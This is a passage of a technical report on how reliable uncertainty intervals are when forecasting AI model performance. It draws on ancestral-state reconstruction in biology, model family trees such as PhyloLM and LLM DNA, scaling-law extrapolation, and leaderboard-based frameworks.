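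When the original virus was added as a known "fossil", the true values for the other six ancestors fell inside their intervals, but only because the intervals became four to five times as wide. One interval extended below zero. The average error of the six central estimates rose slightly, from 34% to 38%. The fitted model still had no term for a trend, so the fall from 3.02 counted as random movement and raised the estimate of σ². Oakley and Cunningham also tried attaching the original virus as an unchanged side lineage, as old as the eight descendants. That also widened the intervals, but they contained only three of the seven true values.

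Traits that changed slowly were easier to reconstruct. Plaque shape, the least variable trait, had an average error of 14.4%, compared with 39.7% for diameter and 158% for a measure of how well the virus destroys bacteria in liquid.

Reconstructions have also matched real fossils poorly. *Testing the accuracy of methods for reconstructing ancestral states of continuous characters* (Webster and Purvis, 2002) applied six methods to 20 kinds of foraminifera, single-celled marine organisms with shells, and compared the estimates with fossils from close to the positions of 13 ancestors in the family tree. Every method did worse than giving all the ancestors the average of the measured fossils, a guess nobody could have made without those fossils. A trend towards larger size confounded the size estimates. The methods also estimated shape very poorly, even though it had no trend, so correcting for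 a trend may not be enough. *Lizards in an Evolutionary Tree* cites both this study and the virus study as evidence that trends ruin reconstructions, and lists a 2001 paper by Polly as a contrary case.

### How much fossils help

Gearty, Allen and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Impact of Fossil Age on Reconstructing Trait Evolution*, asked how many fossils a biologist needs to identify the right model. They simulated 15,000 trees and generated traits on each one from five types of model, including Brownian motion with and without a trend. They then checked whether the best-fitting model was the one that had produced the data, and whether it fitted clearly better than the rest. Both were true in 24% of cases without fossils, and in 44.1% when fossils made up 10% of the tips.

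Part of that rise comes from including simulations with a trend. Gearty and colleagues left these out of the 24% because a trend cannot be identified from a tree without fossils. With fossils, trends were easy to recognize, and the right model fitted best in 92.6% of the trend simulations. For Brownian motion without a trend, fossils lowered the share of correct and clear answers from about 20% to about 5%, because more of the alternative models became plausible.

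Old fossils were more useful than recent ones. When the trend was weak, the right model fitted best in 93.2% of cases if the fossils clustered near the root and in 82.6% if they clustered near the present. An early release from a family of AI models should likewise help more in estimating the trend than an additional recent release.

In simulations by Gearty and colleagues, when plain Brownian motion fitted best on a tree with 50 tips, a different model had produced the data 58.3% of the time, compared with 17.5% on a tree with 1,000 tips. These shares depend on which models they simulated, and they tested the choice of model without checking the coverage of intervals. Still, few AI developers have published anything like 1,000 related AI models, so a good fit to Brownian motion is weak evidence that a family's scores follow it.

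Fossils can improve the estimates themselves if the fitted model includes a trend, unlike the model in the virus study. *Early Arrival and Climatically-Linked Geographic Expansion of New World Monkeys* introduces a method that estimates the trend and the ancestral values together. On simulated trees with 20 fossils, its estimates accounted for 92% to 99% of the variation in the true ancestral values, depending on the setting. Because a fossil's position in the tree is often uncertain, Slater and colleagues (2012) turn fossil evidence into a rough starting range for an ancestor's value. They report that this works well even when the range is not exactly centred on the truth. A forecaster could likewise turn an old leaked score for an internal base model into a rough starting range.

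In some families, fossils make little difference and the choice of model matters much more. Puttick and Thomas (2015), in *Fossils and living taxa agree on patterns of body mass evolution*, estimated the weight of the first member of Afrotheria, the group of mammals that includes elephants and aardvarks. A Brownian motion model gave 1.45 kg, with a 95% interval of 0.31 to 6.82 kg. A model that allows occasional large jumps fitted better and gave 0.10 kg, with an interval of 0.02 to 0.95 kg. The two intervals overlap, but each excludes the other's central estimate. The animal's true weight is unknown, so the comparison does not measure coverage, but it does show that a 95% interval can leave out a large source of error, the choice of model. Revell (2026), in *Ancestral Reconstruction*, warns that even a broad interval can miss the true ancestor when the model is wrong. A new training recipe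 could produce similar jumps in AI models.

### Family trees of AI models

To apply any of these methods to AI, the forecaster needs to know how the models are related, and developers often do not publish this. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, infer it from what the models write. They treat a model as a population, the beginning of a text as a gene, and each possible continuation as a variant of that gene. The procedure has five steps:

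1. Take 128 beginnings of text from a collection of mathematics or code, and cut each one off after 20 to 100 characters.
2. Have every model continue each beginning 32 times.
3. Keep the first four characters of each continuation, since different models divide text into different units.
4. For each pair of models, calculate a similarity *S* from how often they produce the same continuations, and convert it to a distance, −ln *S*.
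5. Build a tree from the distances with neighbour joining, a standard algorithm in genetics.

If *p* and *q* are the shares of the two models' answers that match a given continuation, then

*S* = Σ*pq* / √(Σ*p*² × Σ*q*²),

where the sums run over all beginnings and continuations. Suppose there is only one beginning. Model A continues it one way 75% of the time and another way 25% of the time, while model B splits evenly between the two. The top of the fraction is 0.5 and the bottom is √(0.625 × 0.5) = 0.559, so *S* is 0.894 and the distance is 0.11. Identical shares give a distance of zero, and models with no continuation in common are infinitely far apart.

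The resulting trees cover 111 open models and 45 closed ones, and mostly group models into their known families. For five models in the Mistral family whose true relationships are known, the reconstructed tree had the same branching pattern as the true one.

Yax and colleagues then used the similarities to predict scores on six benchmarks. They reduced each model's similarities to 15 numbers, fitted a formula to about 100 models, and tested it on a family left out of the fit. They used only open models, because the distances for closed models are slightly biased and developers had measured those models' scores under different conditions. They report that the distances predict performance, which supports the idea that related models score alike, but the formula gives a single score for each model, without a range.

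A forecaster could use the errors on left-out families to build a conformal interval. Errors within a family tend to be correlated, so it is safest to count each family as one calibration case. The analysis centres on eight open families, which is too few for a 90% conformal interval because that needs at least nine errors. A forecaster also has to query a model to calculate its distances, and outsiders cannot query an unreleased model.

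Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object in *LLM DNA* that PhyloLM relies on the first few characters of an answer, which may not reflect whole sentences. Their method gives each model 600 prompts, 100 from each of six public datasets. A separate language model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents the answer's meaning. The method then joins these lists end to end and uses a fixed random formula to compress them into a short list, which they call the model's DNA.

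Wu and colleagues define a model's DNA as a representation for which the distance between any two models' DNAs is between *c*₁ and *c*₂ times the distance between their behaviours, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are fixed positive numbers. A small change to a model, such as light fine-tuning, therefore leaves its DNA nearly the same, and models with similar DNA behave similarly. Wu and colleagues prove that such a representation exists for any finite set of models, and that its length needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of models.

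The tests covered 305 models from 153 organizations. The method matched or outperformed earlier ones at tasks such as detecting which models are related. Its tree reflects the order in which models appeared and the industry's move away from designs that read the input in a separate part of the network. The method also inferred relationships that nobody had documented, which are harder to verify.

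According to the tree, some families change faster than others. If their scores also change at different rates, a single σ² for the whole tree would make intervals too narrow for the fast families and too wide for the slow ones.

Neither kind of distance can serve directly as a branch length in ancestral reconstruction. Two models can word their answers very differently and get the same score, and a small change in wording can accompany a large gain in mathematics. The forecaster would have to estimate how much score variance corresponds to each unit of distance. PhyloLM's trees also have no root, so the forecaster must use release dates or other records to decide which end is the oldest. A tree also gives every model one parent, which is wrong for a model made by merging two others.

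AI researchers have an advantage over biologists because many of the ancestors are still available. Developers have published base models alongside the fine-tuned versions that descend from them. A researcher could repeat the hidden-score test used for bridge intervals by hiding the base models' scores and computing intervals for them from their descendants' scores. The test would have to cover many separate families, and the descendants would need different release dates for the method to detect a trend.

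## How uncertain is a forecast from small training runs to a large one?

Before developers pay for a large training run, they often want to know how good the resulting model will be. They train a series of much smaller models, fit a formula to the results and extrapolate. The best-known formula comes from DeepMind's 2022 work on a language model called Chinchilla:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

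*L* is the model's loss, *N* is its number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on. The forecaster estimates *E*, *A*, *B*, α and β from the small runs. *E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss due to limited data. With the published Chinchilla exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, multiplying *N* by ten cuts *A*/*N*^α by 54%, and multiplying *D* by ten cuts *B*/*D*^β by 48%.

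Training compute *C* is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. If the developer always splits it optimally between model size and data, both terms shrink at the same rate, and the loss depends only on *C*. With the exponents above, the reducible loss (*L* − *E*) is proportional to *C*^−0.15, so ten times as much compute reduces it by about 30%.

Small errors in the pilot runs can become large errors in the forecast. Suppose three runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and reach losses of 2.700, 2.408 and 2.201. The curve through them has a floor *E* of 1.70 and predicts a loss of 1.88 at 100,000 units, 1,000 times the compute of the largest run. If the third loss had been 0.01 higher by chance, the floor would be 1.80 and the forecast 1.93, a change five times as large as the change in the measurement. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes two sources of this effect. The first is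 error in the exponent, whose effect grows in proportion to the logarithm of the distance between the pilot runs and the target. The second is uncertainty about the floor, which adds to the first.

### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's final loss that the company made shortly after training began. The loss was measured on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a curve of the form *L* = *aC*^*b* + *c* to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and used no results from the GPT-4 run itself. The final loss was very close to the prediction.

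OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a programming benchmark, using models trained with at most 1/1,000 of its compute. It registered these predictions before GPT-4 finished training. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows a close match between prediction and result for the third-easiest group and describes the other predictions as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The method extrapolates from small models' success rates, so it is of little use for problems that those models never solve.

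OpenAI gave no intervals for these predictions. The results show that the central estimates were good, but there is no stated range to check.

Researchers have since made similar forecasts in other fields. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to small models of particle-physics data and predicted the losses of five larger ones, which used up to 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The largest error was 0.66%. *M3* (2026), which models trading in financial markets, predicted the losses of a 1.27-billion-parameter model from models with up to 366 million parameters, with an average error of 0.53%.

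Percentage errors in loss can be misleadingly small, because much of the loss may be irreducible. In the three-run example, 1% of the predicted loss is 0.019, or about a tenth of the reducible loss. Lowering the loss by that much would take about twice the compute.

### Propagating errors from the fitted parameters

One way to make an interval is to calculate how errors in the fitted numbers affect the forecast. Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, used the standard formula

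σ² = *J*ᵀ Cov(θ̂) *J*.

Here θ̂ is the list of fitted numbers, and *J* lists how much the forecast changes when each of them changes slightly. Cov(θ̂) describes how uncertain the fitted numbers are and how their errors are correlated. The 95% interval is the forecast plus or minus σ times a value from Student's *t* distribution. That value is about 2 when there are many runs.

In the three-run example, the chance error raised the floor by about 0.1 but also made the curve steeper, which lowered the predicted reducible loss by about 0.05. A forecaster who treated errors in the floor and the exponent as independent would miss this offset and calculate the wrong interval width.

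Nezhurina and colleagues applied the method to two types of model that learn from images and their captions. They predicted the accuracy each model would reach on ImageNet, an image recognition test, without being trained on its examples. For a CLIP model, they predicted 79.6%, with an interval of 78.8% to 80.4%, and the measured accuracy was 79.2%. For a MaMMUT model, they predicted 82.0%, with an interval of 81.5% to 82.6%, but the model they released scored 80.3%, 1.2 points below the interval.

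Repeated data may explain the miss. The forecasts assumed that the training images would be mostly new, but both real models were trained on each image about nine times. An outsider forecasting an unreleased model usually doesn't know such details, so the interval would need to allow for them.

Even if the assumptions about data are right, these confidence intervals describe uncertainty about the curve and leave out the scatter of individual models around it. The fit also kept only the lowest error rate at each level of compute for each model design, so a typical new run, with less well-chosen settings, would tend to do worse than the curve.

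### Bootstrapping the fit

The bootstrap, which refits the formula to random resamples of the runs, avoids the approximation in the σ² formula. But it has the same gap. The error of a forecast is the sum of two parts:

new loss − forecast = (true curve − fitted curve) + (new loss − true curve).

Refitting the curve to resampled small runs measures only the uncertainty in the curve. It does not measure how far the large run, which nobody has done yet, will land from that curve. Two runs with identical settings end with different losses because their random starting values and the order of their data differ.

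If the bootstrap forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.005 and individual runs scatter around the true curve with a standard deviation of 0.010, the bootstrap's 90% range will contain only about 54% of new results.

M3's bootstrap gave a 90% interval of 0.281 to 0.485 for α and 5.065 to 5.529 for *E*. According to the paper, these ranges leave out the randomness of training, because there was only one run for each combination of model size and data. Most scaling studies have the same limitation. In one public set of language-model runs that Bryant and Liu analysed, 214 of 232 combinations of settings had a single run. Repeated runs usually had similar losses, with a median spread of 0.027, but in three cases they differed by 0.17 to 0.36.

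A forecaster can add the missing scatter by adding to each bootstrap forecast a randomly chosen error from the original fit. This works if large runs scatter as much as small ones and the formula has the right shape. The shape is wrong if, for instance, the forecaster in the three-run example leaves out *E* and fits a straight line to the logarithms of loss and compute. That line matches every pilot run to within 1%, but at 100,000 units it predicts a loss of 1.61, which is 14% too low and below the true floor. Resampling errors of less than 1% would not make the interval wide enough to include the true value.

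Bootstrap intervals can also be wrong for numerical reasons. The original Chinchilla paper gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that determines how the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the data and got an 80% interval about 50 times as wide. They concluded that the original fitting program had stopped too early on each resample, so the estimates barely moved from their starting values. An interval as narrow as the published one would require more than half a million training runs, compared with about 240 in their data.

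### Bayesian extrapolation

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a prior, which is a set of plausible curves, then gives more weight to those that fit the pilot runs and averages their predictions. Because each curve has a noise level, the result includes the scatter of new runs. Choosing the prior and doing the calculation are difficult.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, trained a neural network to do it. Their method works as follows:

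1. Generate 1.6 million artificial curves with random noise. Some fall smoothly, some have up to three sudden changes of slope, and some fall, rise and fall again.
2. Cut each curve at a random point and show the network the part before the cut.
3. Train the network to give high probability to the values after the cut.
4. Give the trained network the results of real small runs. It returns a probability distribution for each larger scale, from which the forecaster can read off a 90% interval.

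Lee and colleagues tested the network on real curves, most of which show how performance changes with the amount of training data. They compared it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a standard Bayesian method that draws many plausible values for a formula's parameters, and with LC-PFN, an earlier network for learning curves in general. The table gives the average log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that a forecast gave to the true value. Higher values are better.

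| Type of curve | New network | Best MCMC version | LC-PFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 3.33 | 3.02 | 2.43 |
| Language tasks | 2.77 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| Large collection of language-model runs | 2.79 | 2.73 | 2.80 |
| Curves that fall, rise and fall again | 2.57 | 1.25 | 1.32 |

On image classification, the new network's log-likelihood was 0.31 higher than MCMC's, which means it assigned about 36% more probability density to the true values in a typical case. The advantage is much larger on the curves that rise partway, because the prior included that shape. Log-likelihood depends on both accuracy and how well the stated uncertainty matches the actual errors, so a high log-likelihood does not show what share of true values fell inside the 90% ranges.

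The prior also excludes some changes in trend. If an artificial curve was falling at the cut, Lee and colleagues never let it change slope or turn upward later. They argue that such changes are impossible to foresee and that allowing for them would make the forecasts too uncertain. The network therefore learns to predict that a falling curve will continue as it is. In their tests, it failed when it was given only the first fall of a curve that later rose. Its intervals for a much larger model likewise don't allow for anything new happening between the pilot runs and the target.

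### Conformal bands

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from the forecast errors on runs left out of the fit, so the width reflects both the scatter and any fault in the formula that shows up in those errors. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply it to the logarithm of the loss, which makes the interval's width a fixed percentage of the forecast. In their simulation, which resembled the Pythia models, ordinary 95% intervals had a joint coverage of only 61.3% at larger scales, while the conformal 90% intervals reached 89.7%.

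The two methods' different targets do not explain the gap, because an ordinary 90% interval is narrower than a 95% one and so would have covered no more than 61.3%. Measuring joint coverage may make the ordinary intervals look worse than they are individually. Joint coverage usually means how often several values all fall inside their intervals, so three independent intervals that each cover 85% have a joint coverage of only 61%.

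The reliance on a simulation is a more serious limitation. The conformal guarantee still requires exchangeability, so errors at the larger scale must behave like those in the calibration set. A simulation can satisfy this condition because the researcher chooses how the data are generated. In real training, errors may grow with scale or all shift in one direction.

Evidence from outside AI forecasting suggests that intervals can be much less reliable when they extrapolate. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) compared 12 ways to make intervals on seven engineering datasets. When the test cases resembled the training data, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of them on every dataset. When the test cases lay outside the range of the data or in a different physical regime, average coverage fell to between 40% and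 75% for every method that always gave an interval. One conformal method that reweights its calibration cases detected the problem and gave no interval for 98% of the cases that required extrapolation.

Bryant and Liu try to make the calibration errors resemble the final forecast by extrapolating within the pilot runs. To forecast a run with more compute, they do the following:

1. Sort the pilot runs by compute.
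2. Fit the formula to the cheapest 40%.
3. Predict the loss of every remaining run, and record ln(predicted loss) − ln(actual loss).
4. Move the cut up by 5 percentage points and repeat, until the fit includes 85% of the runs.
5. Take the errors that leave 5% of cases on each side, with the usual conformal correction for the number of errors, and apply them to the new forecast.

Suppose the predicted loss is 2.00 and the two errors are −0.01 and 0.03. The 90% interval then runs from 2.00 × *e*^−0.03 to 2.00 × *e*^0.01, or 1.94 to 2.02. It extends further below the forecast because the formula's earlier predictions were more often too high.

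Bryant and Liu compared their own formula with five others on nine sets of runs. One set, Chinchilla, has 245 runs of models with 57 million to 16 billion parameters. For another, they trained models with up to 29 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, often repeating the same data many times. In each test, they held out roughly the 10% of runs with either the most compute or the most distinct data. The table gives the typical error in the logarithm of the loss for four of the six formulas. An error of 0.01 means the predicted loss is off by about 1%. Muennighoff's formula allows for repeated data, and Farseer's lets the exponents vary with model size.

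| Formula | Chinchilla, most compute | TinyStories, most compute | Chinchilla, most data | TinyStories, most data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryant and Liu | 0.008 | 0.183 | 0.008 | 0.056 |
| Chinchilla | 0.023 | 0.167 | 0.027 | 0.063 |
| Muennighoff | 0.019 | 0.079 | 0.021 | 0.063 |
| Farseer | 0.015 | 0.127 | 0.013 | 0.062 |

Bryant and Liu's own formula had the smallest error of the four formulas in three of the four columns and the largest in the other, which is one reason they recommend attaching an interval to any forecast. The conformal bands are wider on TinyStories than on the Chinchilla set, as they should be. They plot the bands next to the held-out losses but do not give the percentage of losses that fell inside the bands.

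On TinyStories, Bryant and Liu's formula had a typical error of 0.076 when they held out random runs and 0.183 when it had to extrapolate to the runs that used the most compute. A conformal interval calibrated on a random split would therefore have been much too narrow for those runs. On the Chinchilla set, the average error was larger for random splits (0.028) than for extrapolation (0.008), so calibrating on a random split would probably have made the intervals too wide.

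Bryant and Liu's procedure makes the calibration more realistic but does not restore the guarantee. It predicts the same expensive runs repeatedly from different cuts, so the Chinchilla set produces about 800 errors from only about 130 different runs. It also pools short and long extrapolations, so the band has the same percentage width whether the new run uses twice the compute of the largest pilot run or 1,000 times as much. A developer whose pilot runs span a factor of 100 in compute cannot use them to measure the errors of forecasts across a factor of 1,000.

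### Forecasting from the start of a run

A developer that has already started the large run can use its early results to forecast later ones. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy on multiple-choice tasks from the first 20% of its training. The network's inputs are the accuracies so far, the amount of compute used between those measurements, and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens of ordinary text. They trained it on data from 144 public training runs, each tested on 66 tasks.

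The network predicts the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the distribution. Hu and colleagues trained each prediction with a penalty that weights overestimates and underestimates differently, except at the 50th percentile, where the weights are equal. For the 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 per point when the true accuracy is above the prediction and 0.1 per point when it is below. As with the interval score, the average penalty is lowest when the network predicts the correct percentile.

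The network's range from the 10th to the 90th percentile contained 77.6% of the true accuracies, against a nominal 80%. A version given only past accuracies, without the token probabilities, reached 74.6%. The tests included new random seeds, a new training dataset, Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. The largest model used to train the network had about 1 billion parameters, so some tests required extrapolating to larger models.

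The 77.6% coverage on real models is good, but it comes from only 18 training runs. Each run contributed many tasks and checkpoints, whose errors are probably related. The figure is also an average, so coverage could be lower for the largest models or late in training. Hu and colleagues suggest adding a conformal step to guarantee the coverage. Outsiders can rarely use the method on an unreleased model, because they would need its early checkpoints or the developer's records of them.

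### From loss to task scores

A well-calibrated interval for a model's loss need not give a well-calibrated interval for its score on a task. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) studied five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They found that each step in calculating accuracy from a model's probabilities weakens the result's relationship with scale.

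Accuracy is hard to predict from loss mainly because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.30 and the most probable wrong answer 0.20, so it chooses correctly. A larger model gives the correct answer 0.40 and that same wrong answer 0.45. The loss on the correct answer falls from 1.20 to 0.92, but the larger model chooses wrongly. To predict accuracy, a forecaster has to predict how the probabilities of specific wrong answers change with scale, and the loss formula has no term for them. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that scaling laws for wrong answers might be possible.

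Forecasters often convert loss to a score with an S-shaped curve. Suppose that on a test with four choices per question,

score = 25 + 75/(1 + *e*^(20(*L* − 1.90))),

and that the 90% interval for the loss is 1.90 ± 0.02. The ends of this interval convert to scores of about 55% and 70%, so an uncertainty of 1% in loss becomes 15 points of accuracy. That range has 90% coverage only if every model lies exactly on the curve. If scores scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5 points, the 90% interval has to run from about 51% to 74%.

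Even when Hu and colleagues gave an S-shaped formula the true loss at each later checkpoint, its accuracy predictions were wrong by 3.56 points on average. Their own network, which did not receive the later losses, was wrong by 1.99 points. The formula's error was about four times as large on the Pythia models and the new architecture as on new random seeds of familiar models.

The conversion from loss to task score can fail completely if the pilot runs are too weak. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that scores on some tasks start to improve only when the loss falls below a certain threshold. If the losses of all the pilot runs are above that threshold, the pilot models score about 25% on a four-choice test, the same as guessing. A curve fitted to those scores is flat, and its interval for the large model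 is narrow and centred near 25%, however well the forecaster predicts the loss. Trends can also reverse. On the Hindsight Neglect task, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did much better than any of them.

Forecasters can avoid the conversion by modelling benchmark scores directly. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* does this with public leaderboard data from many model families.

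## Can public leaderboards predict the benchmark scores of models left out?

Outsiders rarely see a developer's pilot runs, but they can test forecasts on public leaderboards. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard until March 2025 and tested thousands of models on the same questions in the same order. Researchers can hide some of these models' scores, use the rest to predict an interval for each hidden score, and count how many fall inside. Many of the models belong to families with several sizes, so researchers can also check how well the scores of a family's small models predict the score of a large one.

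### From family ability to benchmark score

Peiyao Cai and colleagues take this approach in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They combined two versions of the leaderboard into a dataset of 285 models, 170 families and 12 benchmarks. A fine-tuned version counts as a separate family from its base model, because the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict. Their framework builds up a score in five steps:

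1. Each family has a hidden ability, α, for each of several skills. Across families, each ability follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. A model's skills are θ = α + βᵀ*x*. Here *x* holds the logarithm of the model's size, the logarithm of its number of training tokens, and the product of the two. The effects β are the same for every family.
3. Each benchmark has loadings λ, which set how much it depends on each skill, and a constant *b*, which is higher for easier benchmarks. Together they give η = λᵀθ + *b*.
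4. The expected score is μ = γ + (1 − γ)/(1 + *e*^−η), where γ is the score from guessing, such as 0.25 on a four-choice test.
5. The actual score follows a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1. Its mean is μ and its variance is μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ), where φ is fitted separately for each benchmark.

Four skills were enough, because adding more barely improved the fit. Cai and colleagues tied each skill to one benchmark: MATH for mathematics, IFEval for following instructions, HellaSwag for common sense, and BBH for logic and language puzzles. Mathematical skill depended more on the amount of training data (a coefficient of 0.77) than on model size (0.43). Common sense depended more on size (0.84) than on data (0.38).

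Suppose a four-choice benchmark depends on a single skill, with a loading of 0.8 and a constant of −0.2. A model's family contributes 0.5 to the skill, and its size and data contribute 1.0. Then η = 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.0, and the expected score is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.731, or 80%. If φ is 100, actual scores have a standard deviation of 4.0 points, and 95% of them lie between about 71% and 87%.

That range treats every fitted number as exact. To include their uncertainty, Cai and colleagues build the interval by sampling:

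1. Draw values for β, the loadings and the other shared numbers from a normal distribution that reflects how uncertain the estimates are.
2. Draw the family's abilities from the values that fit the scores of its tested members, with better-fitting values drawn more often.
3. Calculate the untested model's expected score, and draw one actual score from the beta distribution around it.
4. Repeat many times, and report the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the draws.

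The second step uses the best estimates of the shared numbers instead of the values just drawn, so it leaves out a little of the uncertainty.

### Why more data would barely narrow the intervals

Most of the interval's width comes from the third step. When Cai and colleagues fixed all the fitted numbers at their averages and sampled only from the beta distribution, the intervals stayed nearly as wide. In the example, if errors in the fitted numbers moved the expected score by a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the total standard deviation would be √(4.0² + 1.5²) = 4.3 points. The interval would be only 7% wider than if the fitted numbers were exact, so adding hundreds of models to the leaderboard could remove only that extra width.

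Describing each model in more detail could reduce the scatter itself. Models with the same size and amount of data still differ in data quality and post-training, which the framework doesn't include. Cai and colleagues list both as possible additions. They also tried letting φ depend on size and data, which narrowed some intervals and widened others.

The forecast depends heavily on scores from other models in the same family. If the model in the example came from a family with no known scores, the forecaster would have to draw α from the distribution for all families, and the 95% range for the expected score alone would run from about 46% to 92%. The forecaster also needs the model's size and number of training tokens, which developers of closed models seldom publish.

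The framework has no term for a model that is unusually good for its family. It assigns identical skills to two models with the same family, size and data, and assumes that their remaining errors are independent across benchmarks. If a developer redesigned a model and it beat its forecasts on all 12 benchmarks, the framework would treat the 12 errors as unrelated. This would most affect the interval for the model's average score. With a scatter of 4 points on each benchmark, independent errors would shrink to 1.2 points when averaged over 12 benchmarks, but a shared improvement would not shrink.

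### The test on larger siblings

Cai and colleagues withheld ten models, including Qwen 2 72B, Llama 3 70B and Yi 1.5 34B, and computed 95% intervals for their benchmark scores. Each withheld model was about four to ten times as large as the largest model from the same family that remained in the fit. For each test, they also removed models of the same size that other people had derived from the withheld one, because including them would have given away much of the answer.

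According to the paper, nearly all the intervals contained the observed scores, but neither the main text nor the supplement gives a percentage. With ten models and 12 benchmarks, there were at most 120 intervals, and some could not be checked because the true scores were unavailable. Calibrated 95% intervals would miss about six of 120 scores, but "nearly all" could also describe a result with two misses or ten. The reported result therefore doesn't show whether the intervals were calibrated or somewhat too wide or too narrow.

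The 120 intervals are also far from independent. The ten models come from only six model lines, since four of the lines include both a base model and a fine-tuned version. Most of the intervals were narrow. The wide ones were for GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories), where scores do not rise consistently with model size.

The test required extrapolation within each family but much less across the whole dataset. When the researchers withheld Qwen 2 72B, the largest Qwen 2 model left in the data had 7 billion parameters, but the fit could still use the scores of 70-billion-parameter models from other families, such as Llama 2. A forecaster predicting the scores of a model larger than any on the leaderboard has no data from models of that size.

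The supplement does give exact coverage figures, but for confidence intervals on the framework's parameters rather than for prediction intervals. Cai and colleagues simulated data from the framework and checked how often 95% confidence intervals contained the true parameters. For β, coverage ranged from 91% to 100%. It was much worse for some other parameters, and for one benchmark's constant it fell from 90% with 100 families to 73% with 150 and 53% with 200. A likely explanation is that the estimates have a small bias that stays the same while the intervals shrink as families are added. This affects the prediction intervals less, because estimation error is a small part of their width. But the simulated scores followed the framework exactly, so these results are not evidence that real scores do.

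A simpler formula, based on training compute with an adjustment for each model family, predicted the test models' scores more accurately than the framework. Its average error was 4.8 points, compared with 7.1 for the framework with four skills. Without the family adjustment, the formula's average error was 14.2 points, so family information seems to matter more than the detailed structure of skills. The main advantage of Cai and colleagues' method is that it produces an interval.

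### A ceiling set by computing power

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how high a model could plausibly score, rather than its most likely score, from the computing power used to train its base model. This ceiling is the score that 98% of models at a given level of compute do not exceed. The range from zero to the ceiling is therefore a one-sided prediction interval with a nominal coverage of 98%.

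The ceiling follows an S-shaped curve,

*q*(*z*) = *y*₀ + *L*/(1 + *e*^−(*a* + *bz*)),

where *z* is the base-10 logarithm of the number of arithmetic operations in training. The curve starts near *y*₀ and levels off at *y*₀ + *L*. Zhang and colleagues fit it with the same kind of unequal penalty that Hu and colleagues used for their percentiles, here 0.98 for each point by which a model scores above the curve and 0.02 for each point by which it scores below.

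Zhang and colleagues chose a high percentile over the maximum because a single outlier can determine the maximum. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 83% on BBH, while the next best model with the same base scored 36%. The maximum also tends to rise as people submit more models, even if typical results don't improve.

At 10²⁴ operations, the estimated ceilings for post-trained models are 83% on IFEval, 70% on BBH, 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the MMLU exams), 54% on MATH Level 5 (the hardest MATH problems), 54% on MuSR and 42% on GPQA. Base models score close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval.

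### Does the ceiling hold for later models?

Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into a period up to June 2024 and the three quarters that followed. They fitted the ceiling on one period and tested it on the next. In each range of compute, they compared the share of models at or below the ceiling with the target of 98%. The table gives the average size of the difference over six benchmarks and three pairs of periods. It also gives the average penalty on later models, multiplied by 1,000, where lower is better.

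| Type of ceiling | Coverage error, same period (points) | Coverage error, next period (points) | Penalty, next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constant, ignoring compute | 4.1 | 3.6 | 6.23 |
| Separate constant for each range of compute | 1.7 | 2.8 | 5.00 |
| Flexible rising curve | 1.8 | 2.4 | 4.92 |
| S-shaped curve | 1.8 | 2.2 | 4.93 |

An average error of 2.2 points is large when the target leaves only 2% of models above the ceiling. If coverage falls 2 points short, 4% of models exceed the ceiling, twice as many as intended. Coverage can be at most 2 points above the target, because it cannot exceed 100%. A ceiling of 100% on every benchmark would therefore have a coverage error of exactly 2.0 points, lower than any of the four in the table, but it would be useless as a forecast.

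The penalty is the better measure because it also includes how far models fall below the ceiling. If models averaged 40%, the useless ceiling would have a penalty of 0.02 × 0.60, or 12 on the table's scale, more than twice that of the S-shaped curve. Taking compute into account reduces the penalty by about a fifth, and the exact shape of the curve makes almost no difference to it.

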